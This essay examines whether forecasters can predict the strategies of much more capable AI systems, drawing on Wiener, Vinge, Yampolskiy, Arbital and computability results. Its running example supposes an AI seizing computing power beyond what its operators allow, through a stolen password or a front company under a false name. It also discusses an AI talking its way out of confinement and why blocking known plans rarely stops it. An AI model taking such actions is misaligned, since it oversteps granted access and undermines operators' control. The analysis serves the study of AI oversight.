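# Predicting the strategies of far more capable AI systems from simplicity and cost

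## What a simplicity or cost argument claims about an AI's plans

A simplicity or cost argument is a way of forecasting what a very capable AI system would do. The forecaster assumes that the system has some goal, looks for the easiest way to reach it, and concludes that the system would use that way, or at least would not put in more effort than it requires. People use such arguments both to raise and to ease alarm about advanced AI.

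Suppose an AI system is trying to get more computing power than its operators allow it. One person predicts that it would simply steal an administrator's password. Another, told that the system might set up a front company under a false name, earn money through it and rent the machines, replies that a clever system would not bother with anything so elaborate. Without examining a particular system, both people have judged which plans are easy and assumed that the AI would judge them the same way.

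An old objection to forecasts of this kind is that a weaker reasoner cannot foresee how a stronger one will achieve its goals. If that is always true, both forecasts are worthless, and perhaps so is every other statement about what such a system would do. The objection is a good one, but it has limits that depend on what the forecaster is predicting.

### The form of the argument

The forecast about the password has four lines:

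1. The AI wants G (here, more computing power).
2. The cheapest route to G that I can find is R (steal a password).
3. Capable optimisers take the cheapest route.
4. So the AI will take R.

A *simplest-route forecast* predicts that an AI will take a route R because the AI wants a certain result, R is the most efficient route to it, and capable optimisers take the most efficient route. Evidence for the first claim would have to come from the AI itself, such as how its developers trained it and how it has behaved so far. The second claim is only as reliable as the forecaster's search for other routes. The third has some appeal, because a system that uses more resources than it needs for one result has fewer left for the next. But a capable optimiser would supposedly take the most efficient route there is, so the prediction follows only if that is also the most efficient route the forecaster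 has found.

The reply about the front company is a *cost argument*, an inference from what an action would cost an AI to whether the AI would do it. The company would get the system its computing power, but a cheaper plan would too, so the argument concludes that the system will not found the company. Reaching this conclusion is easier than predicting which plan the AI will use. The forecaster needs to find only one cheaper plan that works, such as stealing a password, and she can still be right about the company if the AI chooses an even cheaper plan she never thought of. But she does have to be right that the cheaper plan delivers as much. A stolen password that an administrator cancels within the hour would not provide as much computing power as machines on a two-year lease.

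Cost arguments also serve to predict restraint. Leaving human beings alone, someone may say, would cost a vastly capable AI almost nothing, so it would leave us alone. Here the cheap thing is no longer a route to the AI's goal. It is a small sacrifice of that goal, and a low price makes a sacrifice easy without supplying a motive for it. (The claim that a war against humanity would cost the AI more than it could win is a different one. That is an ordinary comparison of two routes.)

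In conversation, people slip from one of these uses to another, but evidence that supports one doesn't always support the others. Showing that a plan is wasteful gives us a reason to doubt that an AI would adopt it, but doesn't by itself tell us what the AI would do instead.

### Optimisers, goals, plans and outcomes

An *optimiser* is a system that selects actions by how well they serve some goal. Its *goal* is whatever the selection favours. A system doesn't need feelings or consciousness to have a goal in this sense. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning because it picks moves by how much they improve its chances of winning. A *plan* is the series of actions by which an optimiser pursues its goal, along with any provision for what may go wrong. An *outcome* is the state of the world that the plan leads to.

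Someone can predict an outcome while knowing almost nothing about the plan that will produce it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict the plan, which is the series of turns the friend will take. Yet he would bet heavily on the outcome, which is arriving in time for his flight, and he would make the same bet if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He can predict the arrival without a map, but he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the plane, plans competently and knows the streets.

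Some things with a predictable end are not optimisers. One reader commented beneath the essay that a pinball also takes a path that is hard to calculate and finishes in a known place, the hole at the bottom. Another replied that water never climbs a small rise to reach a deeper valley behind it. Optimisers often do the equivalent. A driver going to the airport may first head away from it to reach a faster road, and a chess player may give up a queen to win the game.

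A *capability gap* is how much better one reasoner is than another at finding actions that work in a given *domain*. A domain is a field of action with its own situations, moves and rules, such as a chessboard, a road network or a company's computer systems. A reasoner can be far ahead in one domain without being far ahead in another. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a novice playing against the strongest modern chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he understands it perfectly well in the wider world, and he knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. A gap also requires a domain in which it is possible to do better than the weaker reasoner. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better at that game.

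### Simple, cheap and obvious

"It would simply do X" can mean that X is simple to describe, that X takes few resources to carry out, or that X is obvious to us. These are separate properties, but people often treat proof of one as proof of the others.

A plan is simple to describe if it takes only a few words to state. The length of the description has little to do with how much work the plan takes to carry out. Norbert Wiener used checkers as an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). One sentence can state a policy of perfect play: choose each move in view of the opponent's best reply, your own best answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. Wiener pointed out that it would be impossible for a player to follow this policy.

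A plan's cost is what the optimiser must use up or risk to carry it out, which may be time, money, energy or discovery. A low-cost plan can still take a long time to describe. The friend's fastest route to the airport might run through twenty side streets and take half a page to write down. The visitor, who has glanced at a map once, would have predicted the motorway, which is obvious to the visitor and easy to describe, but at five in the afternoon it may be the slowest road in the city.

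How obvious a plan seems depends as much on the observer as on the plan. A network engineer and a company lawyer would each complete the sentence "the AI would simply..." with a route from their own line of work, and neither would learn anything about the AI by doing so.

The word "elaborate" has the same problem in reverse. The front company sounds elaborate because the story takes a while to tell and because a person would need months of tedious work to carry it out. An AI system might need much less time. Wiener noted that machines, over a limited range of operation, already acted far faster than people and with more precision in the details, and a plan with ten thousand small steps is much less demanding for a system that can do them overnight. The opposite error is also possible, since walking into a building and pressing a button takes a person almost no effort but may be impossible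 for a program that has no body. Somebody has to estimate how much time and effort the front company would take for a particular system, because the length of the story doesn't show that.

### Where the objection came from

Wiener's article appeared in *Science* in May 1960. Later writers quote the line beneath its title: "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers." He was arguing against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and his best evidence was a set of checkers programs at IBM. These programs chose moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time they stopped playing, calculated from the record of earlier games which weights were most closely associated with winning, and resumed with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this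 they could beat the person who had programmed them, though they remained clumsy in the endgame. Wiener reported that people who had played against them found their play original, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen".

Wiener's conclusion was more limited than the famous line suggests. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they would do so only after the machine had finished its task, too late to stop it. A designer who has automated the choice of tactics also loses sight of what many of the machine's operations are for. Wiener's objection rests largely on speed, and would apply to a fast machine no more intelligent than its makers.

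Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, encountered the problem when writing fiction, and he saw intelligence itself as the obstacle. He never wrote his planned sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once attempted something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character a quick tongue or a perfect memory, but can't write the thoughts of a character who outthinks the author, because the author has to come up with those thoughts.

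Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that once entities more intelligent than humans exist, our models of the future will have to be thrown away. He said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were the first to notice this, when they ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Yet he also made a prediction about such entities. If you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" for them that would happen to set you free. Vinge predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

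Yudkowsky's posts of October 2008 made that distinction explicit. In *Belief in Intelligence* he considers a game between Garry Kasparov and "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. Asked to guess either man's next move, he would name the move that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won. The day before, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, he had contrasted the unpredictability of an intelligent agent with that of a random number generator. The negative part of this view, that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, is now called *Vinge's principle*. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play, and gives the reason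 that anyone who could predict the moves would play just as well.

### Two opposite errors

One mistake is to claim to know the AI's plan. Pessimists do this when they say an AI would simply engineer a virus, and optimists do it when they say it would simply trade with us. Both attribute the best plan they can think of to a system that, by their own account, thinks much better than they do. A pessimist can still use the virus to show that an AI could do at least that much harm, but not to predict what it would do.

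The opposite error is to claim that nothing can be known. This is a strong claim, and anyone who held it would have to give up warnings about advanced AI as well as reassurances. Few of the people who stress unpredictability go that far. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even with full knowledge of its final goals. He grants that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also quotes at length two replies to Vinge, neither of which claims to predict a specific plan. Michael Nielsen calls it "ridiculous" to deny that we could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and proposes starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Nick Bostrom expects that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality will make some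 of their behaviour predictable.

The question is now practical because the capability gap is already opening in some domains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long human testers need for the tasks that the models can complete. On the trend of the last few years, that length has doubled roughly every four months. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while work that calls for judgement lags behind. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful.

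## Why a weaker reasoner cannot name a stronger one's moves, and what it can still know

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, illustrates Vinge's principle. Suppose a casual chess player could name the move Deep Blue would make in any position. She could then play those moves herself and be as strong as Deep Blue. Since she isn't, there must be positions in which she cannot name its move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to the people who built Deep Blue. In making a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to intuit its exact moves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

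The argument requires both a game too complicated for perfect play and a predictor who works, in Arbital's phrase, "without machine aid", since anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue can predict the first by running it. A commenter on the Arbital article objected that a person could do this even without a computer, by working through the program's calculations on paper, though he admitted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. He is right in principle, but that person would be running Deep Blue very slowly. She still could not work out its moves by her own judgement of the position.

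The argument also relies on chess moves being easy to make once chosen. Predicting an expert's actions gives you the expert's ability only if all of that ability lies in choosing what to do. A concertgoer who knows the score can predict every note a pianist will play and still be unable to play the piece. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that an AI system will search ten million lines of code for a security flaw without being able to do the search herself.

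### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the principle into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false.

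Line 3 is plausible only if line 1 covers every decision, since guessing one of Kasparov's moves does not make a club player as good as Kasparov. But refuting the supposition that a person can predict *all* the decisions shows only that the person would get at least one wrong. A forecaster could still be right 99 times in 100. Yampolskiy makes the narrower claim in the title of the journal version, which refers to the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

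Even if a weaker reasoner can predict ninety-nine of a stronger one's hundred decisions, the one it misses may be the one that matters. For example, a prison guard might predict everything an inmate does in a day except how he gets over the wall, which is what the guard most needs to know.

Another weakness of line 3 is that it ignores time. Someone who needs a year to reach a decision that the machine reaches in a minute can make the same decision without being as smart. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, lists this one as proved but not rigorously, with the query "definition of superhuman?", because the proof relies on a definition it never states. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the theorem doesn't rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and ask how much imperfect predictability would be sufficient.

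A good deal of prediction is still possible despite the proof. When a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Anyone can say what a superintelligence would answer if it wanted to multiply seven by eight correctly. Statistical forecasts are also still possible, and we can measure their accuracy in chess. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some automata can be predicted even though there is no shortcut for calculating what each cell will do.

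Nor does the proof stop a weaker reasoner from recognising a good plan when someone shows it to her. Many people who could never find a checkmate in four moves can check that it works by trying each defence. Finding the moves and checking them are different tasks, and the proof concerns only a person who can come up with the decisions. (Checking can fail too, if the plan rests on facts that the observer lacks.)

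The difference in intelligence between a predictor and an agent does not always determine how much the agent surprises the predictor, though Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that the two are proportionate. A forced move is predictable however strong the player, and two equally capable players can surprise each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, studied players who are all perfectly rational but uncertain of one another's payoffs. When a player acts on a prediction about her opponent, the opponent may see what she did and change his behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. They concluded that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from observed actions alone. An AI system that watched how its operators acted on their forecasts of its behaviour might be hard to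 predict for this reason, even if it were no smarter than they are.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The woman who cannot name Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat her. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. The more intelligent we think a program is, the less confident we are of its exact actions and the more confident we are of their outcome. This seems contradictory, because the outcome of a chess game depends entirely on the moves.

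Arbital answers with a thought experiment in which Deep Blue plays White and the woman has no idea what it will do. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so she gives each a probability of 5%. Her forecasts are *calibrated*, which means that events she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, because a turn with 20 legal moves yields 20 forecasts of 5% and exactly one comes true. If a later turn has 30 legal moves, she can give each a probability of one in 30 and still be calibrated.

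Imagine a second program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the woman's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. In every position, she assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold this pair of beliefs. It would calculate the chance of a win by adding up the probabilities of all the complete games that end in one:

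P(win) = Σ P(g), for every winning game g,

where P(g) is the product of the probabilities of the moves in that game. Identical probabilities for the moves would give an identical total. But such a reasoner would never have given Deep Blue's 20 moves 5% each, because it could have worked out which of them were good.

The woman can't do that. Suppose, to simplify, that one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and she can't tell which is which. The rules of chess determine which move wins, and she knows the rules, but she can't work out their consequences to the end of the game. If Deep Blue can find the winning move, she should expect it to win, even though she gives each move a 5% chance of being the one it plays. RandomBlue also has a 5% chance of playing each move, but it will win only one time in 20. If winning takes ten such moves in a row, RandomBlue's chance of winning is about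 one in ten trillion.

Deep Blue plays a move because it wins, whereas RandomBlue chooses without regard to which move wins. A list of probabilities for the next move does not show this difference. The woman knows about it from other evidence, such as how Deep Blue was designed to choose moves and its victory over Kasparov.

Standard theories of rational belief have trouble describing her position. Classical Bayesian decision theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that, on this assumption, an agent that knows its future actions will be rational must also know the particular policy it will follow. The theory therefore cannot describe someone who trusts a player without foreseeing its moves. The formal models that could describe this covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents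 that aim for a good-enough result. RandomBlue shows by example that Vingean uncertainty makes sense, but it does not provide a general theory.

### Why a surprising move is probably a good one

A forecaster who gives every move the same probability is equally surprised by any move. Someone who knows a little chess will give some moves higher probabilities than others. Suppose she thinks Deep Blue's best move gives it a 60% chance of winning, several others give it about 55%, and a strange knight move gives it 30%, but Deep Blue then plays the knight move.

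She now knows that Deep Blue rated the knight move above every other move. To keep her estimate of 30% while accepting that Deep Blue judges positions much better than she does, she has to suppose that every other move was worse than 30%. That would mean she had overrated all the good-looking moves. It is more likely that she underrated the knight move. She should therefore lower her expectations for the rest of the game. If RandomBlue had made the same move, she would have concluded that it had drawn a bad move by chance and expected to beat it sooner.

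*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what a weaker chess player learns from a stronger player's surprising move. The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, and neither player can see all of it. The stronger player knows more truths about that structure, and the surprising move is evidence of one of them.

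This inference requires that the player be trying to win and be much better than the observer. People who argue about AI often assume the second condition without checking it. If a system with a mediocre record at business set up a front company when it could have stolen a password, the most likely explanation might be that it made a mistake.

### Relative efficiency

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the term *relative efficiency* for the gap that the inference needs. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The agent may still make many errors that you can't predict.

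*Epistemic efficiency* concerns estimates, and its main example is the price of a heavily traded share. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an uncle who buys Nintendo stock at $14.81 because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. The sellers have heard of Super Mario too. If they hadn't, the first hedge fund to find out would have rushed to buy, raising the price until the news gave buyers no advantage. The price may still turn out to be badly wrong next month, but the uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low. People do sometimes beat the market. Friends of the website's authors made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect it.

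The idea also applies outside markets. Suppose that aliens with millennia more science than ours estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be off, perhaps by a lot. But it would be silly to predict that it will be 10% too low because they will forget how light hydrogen is. If we can think of that mistake, so can they, and they will have corrected for it. If n is the true number and e is their estimate, our expectation of n − e should be zero, however large the actual error is.

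An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. Arbital's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that it would follow strategy X, but you think strategy Y would make more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to you, then either it will not use X, or Y has a flaw that you missed, or X is better than it looks. You still can't be confident that it will use Y. You rely on this kind of efficiency when you rule out the front company because a stolen password would be cheaper.

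A player is efficient relative to you if you should doubt your own analysis when one of his moves looks bad to you. A small advantage in skill is not enough. Someone moderately better than you at chess will usually beat you, but he will sometimes blunder, and you will be right to think so. Most people should look at the board again when Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, seems to have made a mistake, but the chess program Stockfish can find real mistakes in his play.

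Examples of instrumental efficiency are scarce outside games and markets. Arbital held that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown except in very limited domains, and that even the chess programs of its day were not so far ahead of humans that every apparent mistake had to be a good move. One reader suggested Google Maps as another example, then withdrew it because he estimated that when its directions seem stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are. Large companies are not instrumentally efficient either. Arbital pointed out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake.

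Another reader objected that hardly anything important depends on efficiency, because an AI can be dangerous or valuable by being smarter than people in *some* ways, long before it is smarter in every way. Someone replied that the idea is useful as a short answer to people who predict that a very intelligent AI will miss something obvious to them, but granted that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. The objection is stronger when applied to a particular system with uneven abilities. Knowing that the system writes excellent code doesn't justify a forecaster in assuming that it also negotiates leases too well for her to spot its mistakes.

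### Solved games, unknown goals and handicaps

Vinge's principle does not cover solved games such as noughts and crosses. Yet even there, a person who plays perfectly can predict that a game against another perfect player will end in a draw, but cannot always predict the other player's next move. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a perfect player might choose any of them.

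In a richer domain, predicting the outcome requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky's forecast in *Belief in Intelligence* that Kasparov will win depends on Kasparov's wanting to win. If somebody had paid him to lose, his skill would make a loss more certain, and the forecast would be wrong for the same reason that it is normally right. With an AI system we may not have this knowledge. Yampolskiy observes that in most real cases people may know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". A forecaster who doesn't know what a system wants gains little from learning that it is very good at getting it. (She may still be able to guess some of the means it will seek, if nearly any goal would require them.)

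The outcome also depends on the stronger player's resources. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people, and treats the number of pieces he can give up as a measure of how much better he is. But if he gives up enough pieces, a competent amateur will win. To predict that an agent will get what it wants because it is smarter, a forecaster has to know what resources it has and what position it is in.

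### The computability result

Yampolskiy also relates unpredictability to theorems about what computers can calculate. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used one of these theorems to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They began with the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

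Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a safety checker that, given any program R and any input D, correctly reports in finite time whether running R on D will harm humans. To show that this checker is impossible, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I, which by itself can't harm anyone. If that run finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms humans, so it is harmful exactly when T stops on I. A checker that worked for every program would work for HaltHarm, and we could use its answer to determine whether T stops. Since this would work for any T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

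The theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but not that any single program defeats every checker. For one program with one input, the correct answer is either yes or no, so either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will get it right. The hard part is knowing which one is right, and the difficulty depends on the program. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that the halting problem does not rule out predicting whether some programs halt.

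*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property of its input-output behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper infers that nobody can decide any such alignment property of an AGI that can run arbitrary programs. This is partly true even of a single machine, because if a system will run any program it is given, no checker can sort all of its possible inputs into harmful and harmless. But a checker that fails on some possible inputs may still be right about every input the system ever receives.

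Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with *busy beavers*. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its number of states measures how complicated its instructions are. A busy beaver is a machine that does the most work before stopping, among all those with the same number of states. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled which five-state machine was the busy beaver. The best candidate found stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did.

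In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that no five-state machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps and then stops. They went through 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts. Since no universal method exists for this, they wrote many partial ones, each able to handle a large family of machines, and then proved the last 13 cases individually. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result.

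Their paper also shows how quickly the problem gets worse. Some six-state machines already appear to be mathematically hard. One machine with 25 states will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742, is false. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, it will run for ever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. So a particular program can be beyond a particular method of proof. We cannot use the theorem about harm to tell whether a given AI system is a program of that kind.

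Developers also choose which programs they build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress that the impossibility concerns an *arbitrary* AI, and propose building systems out of parts that already have proofs. They point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs. This is hopeless in practice, because an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible values, and the tester would still need a reliable way to judge each output. If engineers run the network in a loop, as they do to make an AI agent, it is no longer guaranteed to stop, but a limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee.

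None of these results depends on a capability gap. A superintelligent checker could not solve the halting problem any more than a human could, and the program it failed on might be unintelligent. The standard is also far stricter than any forecaster needs, because the checker has to be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They note that we run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and are confident for all practical purposes that our phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt we could be as confident about a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot settle the question.

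## Why the cheapest plan we can see need not be the one it takes

A simplest-route forecast can fail even if the forecaster knows the AI's goals and the AI chooses the cheapest plan that works, because she may not have thought of that plan. A simple model gives the probability that the plans she has thought of include the cheapest one.

### Twenty plans out of a thousand

Let N be the number of plans that would work and n the number that the forecaster can see. Assume that no two plans cost the same and that the costs are *exchangeable*, meaning that a plan on her list is no more likely to be cheap than a plan that isn't. It is as if someone had written the costs on cards, shuffled them and dealt one to each plan. Every plan is then equally likely to get the lowest card, so

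P(the cheapest plan is on her list) = n/N.

If a forecaster sees 20 of the 1,000 plans available to an AI, and each plan is equally likely to be the cheapest, the chance that she has seen the cheapest one is 2%. Seeing 40 plans raises the chance to 4%, and she would need to see 500 for an even chance.

Her list is more useful for estimating the cost. Her cheapest plan is one of the thousand, so the cheapest of the thousand can't cost more than it does. If stealing a password would cost the AI 50 units of whatever it is trying to save, it can get its computing power for 50 units or less. This is true whatever n and N are, and it doesn't depend on the shuffled cards. (People who write scenarios of an AI takeover can use the same bound, by describing a plan only to show that something at least that cheap exists.)

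The cheapest plan a forecaster has found sets a ceiling on the minimum cost, but the true minimum is probably much lower. If she draws n plans at random from N possible ones, the cheapest in her sample has an average rank of (N + 1)/(n + 1) among all N. For 20 plans out of 1,000, that is about 48th, so she should expect to have missed about 47 cheaper plans.

The ceiling also depends on her plan working and on the AI being able to find that plan or a better one. If the stolen password doesn't open the machines, she can't infer the AI's maximum cost from her plan. Arbital points out that a program less competent than we are can still surprise us by searching a region of the possibilities that people find hard to handle. Such a program might overlook the password and choose something stranger that costs more. But if the AI knows only 40 plans and these include all 20 of hers, the chance that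 she has listed its choice rises to one half. So her forecast of the plan improves as the capability gap narrows, provided that the AI doesn't start missing plans that she can see.

Exchangeability is the most doubtful assumption. Plans often come to mind easily because they are short and direct or because other people have used them, and plans like that are often cheap. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 plans are short, that the cheapest plan is certain to be a short one, and that the forecaster's 20 are a random selection of the short ones. Her chance is now 20 in 100. Where people have worked on a problem for centuries, such as how to cross a small river, she may do much better than that. (Trained AI systems often take shortcuts too, though not always ones that people had foreseen.)

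There is a reason to expect the opposite when somebody is defending a system. Operators who think of password theft will add a second check at login, so that the plan no longer works. Suppose they block only the cheapest plan on the list of 20. The cheapest remaining plan is on the list only if the two cheapest of the original thousand were both on it, and the probability of that is

(20/1,000) × (19/999) ≈ 0.04%.

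Under the same assumptions, the block would leave the AI's lowest cost unchanged 98% of the time, because the AI already had a cheaper plan. Locks work better against burglars because burglars mostly know the same ways into a house as the people who fit the locks, so n/N is close to one.

### Rich domains and unrecognisable plans

A real forecaster usually can't calculate n/N, because she doesn't know N. She could count the strategies in noughts and crosses, but most practical problems belong to *rich* domains. A domain is rich, relative to us, if its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search and the rules we know don't let us easily exclude outcomes.

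Chess as the rulebook defines it is far too large for us to search, but we can still rule out some outcomes, such as White getting a ninth pawn. A chess game between two people in a room allows more strategies, since a player can also distract his opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Arbital observes that the same might be true even of noughts and crosses. If a program could make its own circuits work as a radio, it might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. A child could play noughts and crosses as well as the program, but would not have included that plan in a list of possible strategies.

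A rich domain may also contain plans that the forecaster would reject if she saw them. Arbital calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it can win with options that we couldn't invent and wouldn't understand if we glimpsed them beforehand.

If we asked someone in the tenth century how people a thousand years later would cool their houses, she would understand the problem and might suggest building in the hills or running a stream through the living room. She would not suggest an air conditioner, which compresses a fluid, lets it give off heat outdoors, and then lets it expand and grow cold indoors. Even if we gave her the blueprint, she would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because she wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

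The tenth-century observer would have to learn some physics before she could check that the air conditioner works, whereas the chess player can check a four-move checkmate that she couldn't have found. The observer's upper limit on the labour needed is still correct. If ten men can divert the stream in a month, the house can be cooled with that much labour or less, whether or not she would recognise the method that takes less.

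The missing facts can be small technical details as well as laws of nature. An AI might know that a certain string of characters makes one server skip its password check. An engineer who didn't know about the flaw would see gibberish and expect an error message.

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that we only partly understand many important domains. Human psychology, for example, is very complicated, and people have found many surprising ways to exploit it. Another argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. It is very unlikely that we are the first generation to know every law that matters.

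We do seem to understand some domains very well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, also gives weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because if physics allowed it, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

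These arguments against strong uncontainability rule out certain results, but strong uncontainability is about methods. We can know a firm limit on what anyone could achieve in a domain and still fail to recognise the best way to approach that limit. For example, thermodynamics rules out a machine that cools a house without using energy, but knowing only this would not help someone invent a compressor.

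The historical argument also has a weakness, because the twentieth century's advantage over the tenth came from centuries of experiments by many people, not from intelligence alone. An AI would also have to get its extra facts from somewhere. In computer security, it might get them by reading code it already has, which could take very little time. Where it would need to run slow physical experiments, we can't tell from the comparison with the tenth century how quickly it could pull ahead.

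Someone who wants to confine an AI might therefore try to make its domain less rich, for example by cutting off every channel except one that carries formal proofs to an automatic checker. It is an open question whether this would leave so few options that we could be confident of knowing them all. People who accept most of the arguments above can still disagree widely about how likely that is.

### Why Occam's razor does not help

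People sometimes use Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, to argue that an AI will take the simplest route. A plan involving a front company with a false name and a two-year lease seems like a complicated hypothesis, so they give it a low probability.

A detailed story about what an AI will do is less probable than a vague one, since each added detail could be wrong. The same applies to a simple plan told in detail, such as the AI stealing a particular administrator's password on a Tuesday night. This is a reason to doubt any fully specified plan, but it doesn't show that an AI prefers plans with fewer steps.

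Occam's razor is a rule for judging which hypotheses about the world are likely to be true, and an AI doesn't choose its plan on that basis. "This AI takes whichever plan costs it least" is a very simple hypothesis about the AI, but it predicts a plan with ten thousand steps if that plan is the cheapest. Similarly, Newton's law of gravity fits on one line but predicts a very complicated path for the Moon.

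Even if we wanted to rank plans by simplicity, we would need a way to measure it. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes a formal version of Occam's razor that ranks hypotheses by *description length*. The description length of x, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in the language L that produces x. K_L(x) depends on L because some languages have short commands for things that take pages of code in others.

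The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. Let L and M be two languages, each general enough to run any program. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that for every x

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, we write an interpreter for M in the language L and put it in front of the shortest M program for x. The result is an L program for x, so K_L(x) is at most K_M(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with L and M swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

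*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as examples of such languages, and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. But the plans people argue about are usually short. "Steal an administrator's password" has 33 characters, or 264 bits at eight bits per character. "Set up a company under a false name and rent the machines" has 57 characters, or 456 bits. These are English sentences rather than shortest programs, but they give an idea of the scale. The password plan is simpler by 192 bits.

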